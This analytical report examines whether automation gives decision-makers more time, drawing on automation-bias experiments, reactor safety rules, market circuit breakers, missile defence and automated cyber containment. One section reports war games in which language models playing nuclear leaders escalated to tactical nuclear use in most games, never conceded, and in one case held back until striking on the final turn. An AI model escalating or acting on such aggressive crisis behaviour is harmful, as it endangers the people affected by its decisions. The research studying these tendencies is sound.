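People may pay less attention to a rival's automation if the rival hasn't used it as a threat. In early 2023, CSIS, an American research organisation, ran randomised crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The games varied how much players knew about a rival great power's use of AI in national security. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that differences in the rival's AI capabilities had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

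This result casts doubt on the hope that automation will reassure a rival. If experienced players ignore how much AI the other side has, they may also ignore a device meant to make its owner calmer, unless somebody explains exactly what it does. The result doesn't contradict Schwartz and Horowitz, who described a particular machine with a known trigger.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) reported on a RAND war game involving autonomous forces. According to RAND's summary, machines that decide quickly, and in ways people don't fully understand, can cause unintended escalation. A war game can't establish how often this would happen, and Wong and colleagues recommended testing more scenarios.

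### Whether people question a machine's advice

Even if automation gives people more time to decide, they can waste it by relying too much on the machine's advice, a tendency called automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser was an AI, and others that it was a human analyst. The instructions also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

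People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Those with the least knowledge and experience had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those who knew the most. People also changed their answers more often when they were less confident in the task. Those who got every practice question wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

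Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the adviser was sometimes right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer. Across all trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser had been thoroughly tested than when it had not, while testing made almost no difference to the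 public.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but they didn't randomly assign people to training. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to trust their own answer over a machine's. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets may also have tried harder because they received a little course credit. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

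The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. These figures probably exaggerate distrust of the AI, because they seem to count participants who were already right, and stayed right when the AI agreed, as rejecting its advice. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, and the number of trials analysed is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice.

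None of this shows whether more time would help. In the first experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and obscured the picture more. Nobody had several extra minutes to check the AI's answer. Neither experiment tested the error behind many missed attacks, in which a machine gives no warning and the person watching it does nothing.

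### Language models in charge of a crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

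At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war was much rarer and occurred three times. The models had eight ways to make concessions, including a minimal one, but never chose any of them. After one model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent reduced its own level of violence only 25% of the time.

That 95% isn't directly comparable with the 9% of Schneider's teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, because those teams made one plan per scenario, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A 9% chance each turn would give a 78% chance over 16 turns, so the length of the games could account for much of the difference. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues provides better evidence because it gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. By Payne's account, the models were significantly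 more aggressive, and the way the researchers framed the scenario strongly affected their choices. Rivera and colleagues also found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts.

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline built into the scenario. The win counts in this table exclude games between copies of the same model.

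| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons, all games | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all of those games, but in only 17% of its open-ended ones. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons.

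GPT-5.2 held back while it could still act later and struck when its last chance was about to disappear. This resembles the haste that a guaranteed response is meant to prevent. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time for each one, so GPT-5.2 wasn't short of time to think. But removing the deadline wouldn't make every model less aggressive. The furthest Claude typically went was to threaten an all-out nuclear attack, with or without a deadline.

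Payne also acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the games differed in more than time. Two of the deadline scenarios were about regime survival and fear of a first strike, while the open-ended ones included a test of an alliance and a power shift between two countries. A leader might fight harder for survival even without a deadline. The game also ends after the last turn, so a model that strikes then avoids the consequences a real leader would face.

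A fairer test would run each scenario twice, once with a deadline and once without. Researchers could also repeat every game many times, since four open-ended games against other models are too few to estimate how often GPT-5.2 would lose. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures may not describe the models a government might use now.

The games also included accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only the affected model was told that this was a mistake. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 started a full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced the less extreme action it had chosen. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

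Governments are exploring language models as advisers, though Payne notes that nobody proposes letting them make nuclear decisions. A test without deadlines could have made GPT-5.2 look safely cautious. But an official who turned to such a model because time was running out would be using it under the conditions in which it was most aggressive.

### An experiment on waiting

None of these experiments compared how long players waited when they were told their retaliation was assured with how long others waited when told it wasn't.

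Such an experiment could be fairly simple. Each player would act as a president who has just received a warning of incoming missiles. New evidence would arrive every minute, and the player could launch at any point before the missiles were due to land. Half the warnings would be false. Players would lose the same amount of money for launching on a false alarm as for failing to answer a real attack.

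The researchers would assign players at random to one of four groups.

| Group | Chance that retaliation survives if the player waits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 0% | The attack would destroy the missiles |
| Submarines | 90% | Most submarines would survive, and an officer could order them to fire |
| Reliable device | 90% | A machine would retaliate after nuclear explosions |
| Imperfect device | 90% | The same machine might also fire by mistake |

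By the earlier threshold formula, players with no guarantee should launch once they think an attack is more than 50% likely, and players in the submarine and reliable-device groups should wait until it's about 91% likely. The researchers could ask players every minute how likely they think an attack is, and check whether they launch at these thresholds. Counting how many players in each group launched on false alarms would also give a rough measure of how much a guarantee reduces mistaken launches, which was only an assumption in the models.

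Comparing the submarines with the reliable device would separate the effect of a guarantee from the effect of automating it. If players waited longer with submarines, they probably didn't trust the machine, even though they knew the odds were the same. The imperfect device would show whether the risk of a misfire made players more careful or made them hurry to finish before one happened.

A second version could add a rival who must decide whether to strike first, and vary whether the rival knows about the device. That would test whether a guaranteed response calms both sides or only the side that has it. A third could give players the raw sensor data and record how often they looked at it, to see whether they used the extra minutes to check the machine's assessment.

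The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental war games about how AI affects people making hard decisions. The main obstacle would be finding enough players. To reliably detect a drop in mistaken launches from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 players in each group. If teams of five made the decisions, as in a cabinet, each group would need about 1,000 people. It would therefore make sense to start with individuals and then test the clearest results on smaller groups of officers and officials.

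## Automatic protection in reactors, stock markets and missile defence

Machines in three other fields have for decades acted before people do, with real money and lives at stake. Reactors shut down automatically, stock exchanges' computers halt trading when prices plunge, and missile defences fire at incoming rockets. Unlike the experiments, these fields have a record of how people used the time they gained when the machine worked.

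### Thirty minutes without an operator

A reactor's protection system continuously measures quantities such as power, temperature, pressure and the flow of cooling water. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If a measurement passes a set limit, the system cuts the current, the rods drop, and the chain reaction stops within seconds.

The fuel remains dangerous because its radioactive by-products keep giving off heat. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about 200 just after shutdown and about 40 an hour later. Without cooling, the fuel would melt, so emergency pumps also start automatically.

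Regulators want this equipment to work without human help at first. According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" after a safety system starts. The association of western European nuclear regulators has a similar rule for reactors, but it counts from the start of the accident, while ONR counts from the first indication in the control room that the safety system is needed. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

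Operators may act sooner under the rule, but designers can't rely on them to do so. Suppose an alarm sounds at noon and a second pump must be running by 12:50. Operators might understand the problem by 12:10, but the designers must assume they won't act until 12:30. If starting the pump takes eight minutes, it will be running by 12:38, and the design passes with 12 minutes to spare. If operators needed 45 minutes to diagnose the fault, the pump wouldn't be running until 12:53, and the designers would have to change the plant.

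ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a systematic study of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. Less time may be enough in simple situations, such as when a crane driver hears an alarm and only has to stop the crane.

The half hour depends on capacity as well as automation. If a pump uses ten tonnes of water a minute, its tank must hold at least 300 tonnes. If the tank ran dry after eight minutes, operators would be almost as rushed as before, even if the pump had started perfectly.

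The rule also covers only accidents that designers planned for. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators that powered the cooling systems, and the operators had to improvise.

### Three Mile Island: undoing a correct response

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Within about ten seconds, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to replace the water.

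The operators believed the valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. But the light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. Another instrument showed water rising in the tank that regulates the pressure, and their training had taught them never to let that tank fill completely. Steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank while the core was losing water. Within about five minutes of the start of the accident, the operators had shut off one emergency pump and reduced the flow from the other.

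The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing a backup valve. About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages.

The automatic system had given the operators time to look for the leak, but they didn't know they had that time. Later that year, American officers correctly rejected NORAD's false warning because they could see what the satellites and radars had detected. At Three Mile Island, the light didn't show the valve's position, and extra time did little to correct what the light had led the operators to believe.

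Under ONR's guidance, operators shouldn't be able to disable a working safety system during the first 30 minutes while the signal that triggers it is still present. They can start the system early, or repair it if it fails. This lock would probably have kept the emergency pumps running at Three Mile Island, because the low pressure that triggered them persisted. Designers can accept it because an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs money. A similar lock on an automatic missile launcher would remove the last chance to correct a false alarm.

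### Halting a falling market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. Exchanges responded by introducing market-wide "circuit breakers", automatic trading halts meant to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in panic. The current rules appear in *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) from the SEC, the American securities regulator. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The first two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

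The original 1988 rules set the first threshold at a 250-point fall in the Dow, which was then 12%. Share prices rose so much that by early 1997 a 250-point fall was less than 4%. The trigger had become three times as sensitive without anyone changing it, and the exchanges had to raise the threshold.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, traders were already nervous about Greek debt when a large investor began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the investor used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

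When other traders passed contracts back and forth, the volume rose and the program sold faster. If trading doubled from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program's target would double from 1,800 to 3,600. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy such contracts and soon resell them never held more than 6,000 between them, far too few to absorb the sale. The contract's price fell 5% in about four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

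Many investors had also left stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. These orders spare investors from watching the market all day. But if thousands of investors choose similar levels, one sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange's computers detected that such a chain of orders was about to push the price beyond a set range, and they stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set a new opening price. The price steadied and had nearly recovered by 3:08.

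Five seconds is too short for most people to understand a crash, so the pause mainly gave other machines time to send buy orders. It also interrupted the chain of sales, and the timing of the recovery suggests it helped. Buyers might have returned anyway, but fewer than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained when the pause began, so more selling could have driven the price much lower.

The pause also covered only one market. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and exchanges later cancelled them. The New York Stock Exchange had its own system for slowing trade in individual shares. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators, reports disagreement over whether this system helped. Some thought it had made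 matters worse by sending orders to exchanges that were still trading at full speed and had few buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to arrive. Exchanges now halt the whole market together, though in March 2020 staff at the Chicago exchange still stopped trading by hand, about a minute after the others.

### Selling before the doors close

An investor who expects a trading halt may hurry to sell before it begins. Economists call this the "magnet effect" because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* how this can arise even if nobody panics. Investors can't sell during a halt, even if bad news arrives. As a halt gets closer, fewer people want to hold shares through it, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That fall makes a halt more likely and gives the next investor more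 reason to sell.

This is the "use them or lose them" problem again, but here the safety device creates it, because anyone who waits loses the chance to act.

In January 2016, China's new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The table compares the two days when the rules halted trading with the four American halts of March 2020.

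| Day | First halt | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| China, 4 January 2016 | 1:12 p.m. | Fell to 7% within seven minutes of reopening, and the market closed for the day |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 9:42 a.m. | Fell to 7% within two minutes of reopening, and the market closed for the day |
| United States, 9 March 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | Ended the day down 7.6% |
| United States, 12 March 2020 | 9:35 a.m. | Ended the day down 9.5% |
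| United States, 16 March 2020 | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | Ended the day down 12% |
| United States, 18 March 2020 | 12:56 p.m. | Ended the day down 5.2% |

China's regulator suspended the rules after four trading days. In a statement quoted in SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it denied that the rules were the main reason for the slump but said a magnet effect had made the falls faster. The thresholds were also too tight for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, noted that they would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, compared with 13 in the United States.

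In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested for the magnet effect using second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a threshold for halting trading, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, but ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price would be lower didn't rise. In a comparison period without the circuit-breaker rules, jumps didn't become more likely when the index moved far enough that the rules would have caused a halt.

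That comparison makes it less likely that the falling market alone caused the jumps. Jian and colleagues also report that there was no major economic news while the rules were in force, but this is hard to accept because SHINE describes a sharp fall in the yuan that week, weak manufacturing figures, and fears that large shareholders would sell when a six-month ban expired. The evidence supports a magnet effect but can't show how much of the fall the rules caused.

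Researchers also disagree about March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the working group consisted of exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies, advised by large trading firms, and was judging the industry's own rules. Prices might have steadied without the halts, too.

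Independent evidence is mixed on whether circuit breakers have a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, but the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices had appeared to fall faster near the threshold. Chen and colleagues found in American data from 2013 to 2020 that volatility rose more and more steeply as a halt came closer. Chen told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the market had shown no obvious signs of breaking down in March 2020 and would probably have been fine without the halts.

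Part of the difficulty is that three of the four American halts came within six minutes of the opening. Futures had already fallen by their overnight limit, so many investors had decided what to do before the share market opened. On 16 March, the halt began one second after the opening, so few investors could have rushed to trade before it. For the same reason, the halt didn't give them time to think before a panic, though it did give exchanges time to collect orders.

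### Iron Dome and the time to hold back

In missile defence, the automatic response stops some of the harm, and leaders then decide what else to do. Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011. Radar tracks each rocket, and a computer predicts where it will land. The battery launches interceptors only at rockets that threaten towns or important sites, usually with a soldier's approval. Israel says Iron Dome stops around 90% of the rockets it fires at. The American physicist Theodore Postol argued from videos of early interceptions that the true rate was far lower.

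Iron Dome may give Israeli leaders more time to decide by reducing the number of people rockets kill. The public may demand an invasion within days if many people die, but if few rockets get through, leaders can wait for talks or choose a smaller response. In November 2012 Israel called up tens of thousands of reservists during a conflict with Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, but accepted a ceasefire after eight days without launching a ground invasion. Israeli officials gave Iron Dome some of the credit.

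Its critics answer that leaders can also use the time to avoid a settlement. Protected voters put less pressure on their government to end a conflict, and the government can keep bombing while its own people suffer few losses. For example, if rockets would kill two people a day and the public will tolerate 12 deaths, leaders have six days. A system that prevents 90% of the deaths gives them 60 days, which they can use to negotiate or to prolong the war.

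The record of Israel's four largest conflicts in Gaza before October 2023 doesn't settle the matter.

| Conflict | Iron Dome in use? | Length | Ground invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 to January 2009 | No | About 22 days | After 7 days |
| November 2012 | Yes | 8 days | None |
| July to August 2014 | Yes | 50 days | After 9 days |
| May 2021 | Yes | 11 days | None |

Two of the three conflicts with Iron Dome ended without an invasion, but the third, in 2014, was also the longest. The Israeli government's aims and foreign pressure for a ceasefire also differed between conflicts. The 2014 invasion began after Hamas fighters entered Israel through a tunnel, where interceptors could not stop them. Hamas also tried to overwhelm the defences with larger salvos, and in October 2023 it combined thousands of rockets with a ground attack. Critics of Iron Dome see that attack as evidence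 that years of relative safety had encouraged Israeli leaders to leave the conflict unresolved. But those leaders had other reasons for their policy, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the system.

Even a defence that works badly may lead leaders to hold back. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States sent Patriot missile batteries to Israel, partly to persuade it not to retaliate for Iraqi missile attacks. Israel stayed out of the war, although later analyses found that the Patriots had probably stopped few of the missiles. American pressure also mattered, but the case fits the earlier point that a guarantee restrains only leaders who believe in it.

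### The Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft

Patriot crews have far less time to decide than the leaders they protect. A ballistic missile may be within range for only a minute or two, so the designers automated much of the target identification and allowed the system to fire without a further human order.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification equipment was apparently not working. A British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad and that the Patriot crew's training had encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have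 reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Radar data had again appeared to show an incoming missile. By some accounts the crew only meant to get the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

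A Pentagon advisory board later pointed out that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged about nine Iraqi missiles. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would have engaged about two friendly aircraft, nearly a fifth of all its engagements. Designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which more of the targets would have been real and hesitation would have been more dangerous. The board wanted crews to have more control and better information about the aircraft around them.

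In the Tornado case, the automatic system identified a target early but created pressure to fire before better evidence arrived. It processed the signal quickly, but the crew's training discouraged them from using the time saved to question the result.

### What nuclear retaliation lacks

The three fields differ in how easily people can reverse an error, how well the trigger identifies the danger, and whether anyone tries to defeat the trigger.

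| Automatic response | Can people undo a mistake? | How good is the trigger? | Does an opponent adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown and cooling | Yes, usually at the cost of lost power | Several sensors measure the danger directly | There is usually no opponent |
| Trading halt | Yes, by reopening the market | The price is exact but doesn't separate panic from bad news | Traders may sell before the halt |
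| Interception of a rocket | A wasted interceptor costs money | Radar can follow the rocket and predict where it will land | The attacker can fire larger salvos or use tunnels |
| Patriot fire at a supposed missile | No, if it destroys a crewed aircraft | An aircraft can resemble a missile | The attacker can use decoys or fly differently |
| Nuclear retaliation | No | Explosions are clearer than a radar warning, but neither shows who attacked or why | An enemy can fake an attack or disable the device |

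Engineers can set a reactor to shut down on fairly weak evidence because a mistaken shutdown does little harm and they can start the reactor again the next day. Automated containment in cyber defence can often be reversed too, though it faces an opponent who adapts. Nuclear retaliation cannot be undone, so a device that automates it needs a much stricter trigger, which makes it more likely to miss a real attack.

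An automated response to nuclear attack also lacks practice under real conditions. Operators can test a reactor's shutdown system and learn from every unplanned shutdown, and Iron Dome's engineers can study each barrage and improve the software before the next. A nuclear enemy might need to fool the system only once, and the defenders might first see the trick during the attack.

Cooling water and interceptors prevent harm when they work, so they can give people time to decide even if nobody else knows about them. Retaliation can't stop warheads already on their way, so guaranteeing it gives a leader more time only if the leader fears being unable to retaliate.

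The reactor rule's requirement for capacity suits nuclear forces better than its automatic trigger does. Submarines at sea and communications that keep working for days serve the same purpose as a tank with enough water for 30 minutes, because they give people time to understand what has happened before they have to act. If a government also adds an automatic nuclear trigger, it should reverse ONR's rule about operators and make the device easy for people to stop and hard for them to set off.

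## Automated cyber defence: containing an attack or striking back

An intruder who breaks into an accountant's laptop usually wants something on another machine, such as the customer database or the backups. While the intruder has only the laptop, the defenders can end the attack by disconnecting it from the network. Once the intruder has reached other machines, the defenders may have to search the whole network. The decision window for containment therefore closes about when the intruder reaches a second machine.

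### How fast intruders move and how fast people react

CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, measured this time in criminal intrusions during 2025. The average was 29 minutes, down from about 48 the year before, and the fastest intruder took 27 seconds. Feminella and Keyes (2026), in *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, give an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four for incidents that their company, ReliaQuest, investigated. Stealing data takes a little longer. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the fastest quarter of intrusions led to data theft within 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier.

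Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. As a result, defenders who receive a minor malware alert now have almost no time to act before something worse happens.

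These companies sell defences and mostly see their own clients' incidents, so their averages may not be typical. Containing a compromised machine five minutes faster also makes little difference if the intruder has already been there for months. In Kutscher's data, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, and for espionage the median was 122 days.

Human teams are usually slower than the average criminal. In AirMDR's *The Lean Security Team Index* (2026), a survey of 141 managers at small and medium-sized companies, 77% said they looked at new alerts within an hour. Only half had an outside firm that would respond at two in the morning on a Saturday. Investigating an alert then takes roughly 75 minutes on average, according to Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026). An analyst who started immediately would finish about 46 minutes after the average intruder had moved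 on.

Most alerts have to wait because there are so many. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that large organisations get more than 3,000 a day, and that many of them leave nearly half uninvestigated. Investigating 3,000 alerts at 75 minutes each would take about 470 people a full eight-hour shift. Crowley (2025) found in *SANS SOC Survey 2025* that full security teams most commonly have two to ten people. Outside help may also be hard to hire. In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, Kobie (2026) reports that some firms blame AI for the rise in attacks, though others disagree about how bad the shortage is.

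In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences. The attacks used no new weaknesses, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes a case in which an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions broke into an Argentine healthcare organisation in 90 minutes.

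The NCSC also thought that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A company that fixes its known weaknesses often won't need to contain anything. The attacks are also easy to detect for now, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. Automatic containment is best suited to attacks that are easy to detect but move too fast for people.

### One containment, step by step

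This example is invented, but its steps are typical. An accountant leaves a laptop on over the weekend, and at 2:00 a.m. on Saturday someone logs in with a stolen password.

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2:04 | Detection | Software on the laptop reports that an unknown program is reading saved passwords and trying to reach the payroll server |
| 2:04 | Confidence score | The system scores the activity at 92 out of 100, above the limit of 90 for ordinary laptops |
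| 2:05 | Isolation | The laptop drops every connection except the one to the security team, and the system suspends the accountant's account |
| 2:06 | Preserving evidence | The system copies the laptop's memory and recent logs |
| 8:00 | Human review | An analyst reads the evidence and telephones the accountant |
| 9:15 | Decision | The analyst reconnects the laptop, or keeps it isolated and starts cleaning up |

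A score of 92 doesn't mean a 92% chance of an intrusion unless the company has checked past scores against what happened. Many companies keep a list of machines that the system may never isolate by itself, such as a hospital's patient monitors.

Suspending the account stops the intruder from using the same password from another machine. The laptop stays on because switching it off would erase its memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder's program. The one remaining connection lets the analyst inspect the laptop remotely and release it within a minute.

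If nobody reviews the case, the laptop stays isolated and the accountant can't work on Monday. Winnefeld's delayed nuclear strike, by contrast, would go ahead if nobody cancelled it.

### What five minutes of automation can buy

If the time intruders take to reach a second machine follows the exponential distribution from the warning models, with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, then 16% of intruders have reached a second machine after five minutes. After an hour, when a fairly quick team first looks at the alert, 87% have. By the end of a 75-minute investigation that starts then, 99% have.

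Automatic isolation at 2:05 therefore confines about 84% of intruders to one laptop. The analyst can start six hours later and take all morning without giving those intruders any advantage. For the remaining 16%, isolation comes too late and may give the analyst false reassurance. A careful analyst would check the laptop's recent connections before assuming that the attack was over.

The drawback of automated containment is mistaken isolations. A company might have 3,000 alerts a day, one of which is a real intrusion, and a system that catches nine in ten intrusions. An employee loses 2.25 hours to each mistake, through an hour's wait and a 75-minute investigation.

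| Harmless alerts that lead to isolation | Mistaken isolations a day | Employee hours lost a day | Isolations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 68 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 7 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 75% |

As with the Patriots, real targets are so rare that a system wrong about only 1% of harmless alerts is wrong 97% of the times it acts. Automatic isolation can still be worthwhile. If mistakenly isolating a laptop costs $200 and stopping an intrusion early saves $100,000, then by the earlier threshold formula the laptop should be isolated when the chance of an intrusion is above 0.2%. If the machine runs a hospital's records and a mistake would cost $900,000 in cancelled operations, the threshold is 90%.

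The formula leaves out the analysts' time. Thirty mistakes a day would take about 38 hours to investigate, which is nearly a full day's work for five people. While they are busy, employees whose machines were isolated wait longer, and a real intrusion may go uninvestigated. An attacker who learns what triggers the system could also set it off on purpose to shut down the company's machines. One defence is to limit how many machines the system may isolate in an hour without a person's approval.

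### What independent tests have found

Vendors publish many figures for response times, but few independent researchers have tested the products. *Beyond the Hype*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested four commercial malware detectors on 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious. The detectors almost never flagged a harmless file, but they missed 37% of the malware. A system that relied on them to decide which machines to isolate would seldom isolate one because of a harmless file, but it would often do nothing during an attack.

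The good result came from a test that included 982 harmless files, and a perfect score on that many can only rule out an error rate above about 0.3%. That is not precise enough, because the table shows that a company would need to know whether the rate was 0.1% or 0.01%.

Researchers at the University of Florida and Villanova University tested a system closer to containment. Their program, CryptoDrop, halted any software that behaved like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. It stopped all 492 ransomware samples they tried, after a median loss of ten files out of about 5,100. It also halted a popular compression tool, which changes many files in a similar way. The test took place in a laboratory and was published in 2016, so criminals have had years to adapt.

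Oak Ridge researchers also tested six commercial products that gather evidence and automate parts of an investigation. The 24 participants worked more efficiently with them, but their written findings became less accurate and less complete. Senior analysts worried about too much automation. The experiment was small, but it suggests that saving analysts time doesn't guarantee better decisions.

Surveys support the same conclusion. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 79% of respondents use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Crowley warns of confident output "that no one has the expertise to challenge", which could lead to automation bias. Better detection can also give people more to decide. In SC Media's *New 2026 Agentic SecOps Report* (2026), a summary of industry research, a team without AI handles 200 alerts a day and makes 50 decisions.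 With AI, it handles 2,000 alerts and the software closes 1,700, leaving 300 for people to decide. The summary describes this as a tripling of the burden, but by its own figures the number of decisions rises sixfold.

Nobody seems to have done the most useful test, which would switch automatic isolation on for some organisations and off for similar ones, then compare the damage from intrusions. Feminella and Keyes report that ReliaQuest's product contains threats in four minutes on average. If so, it would act faster than most intruders, but the figure comes from the seller and measures speed rather than harm avoided.

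### When the defence causes the damage

Chismon (2026), an NCSC expert, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, whereas defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon thinks a person must weigh each action and answer for it, and that AI agents aren't yet ready for defenders to rely on. The NCSC suggests judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

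Isolating one laptop does well on all five. A new rule on the company's main firewall can be just as quick to reverse, but it affects everyone.

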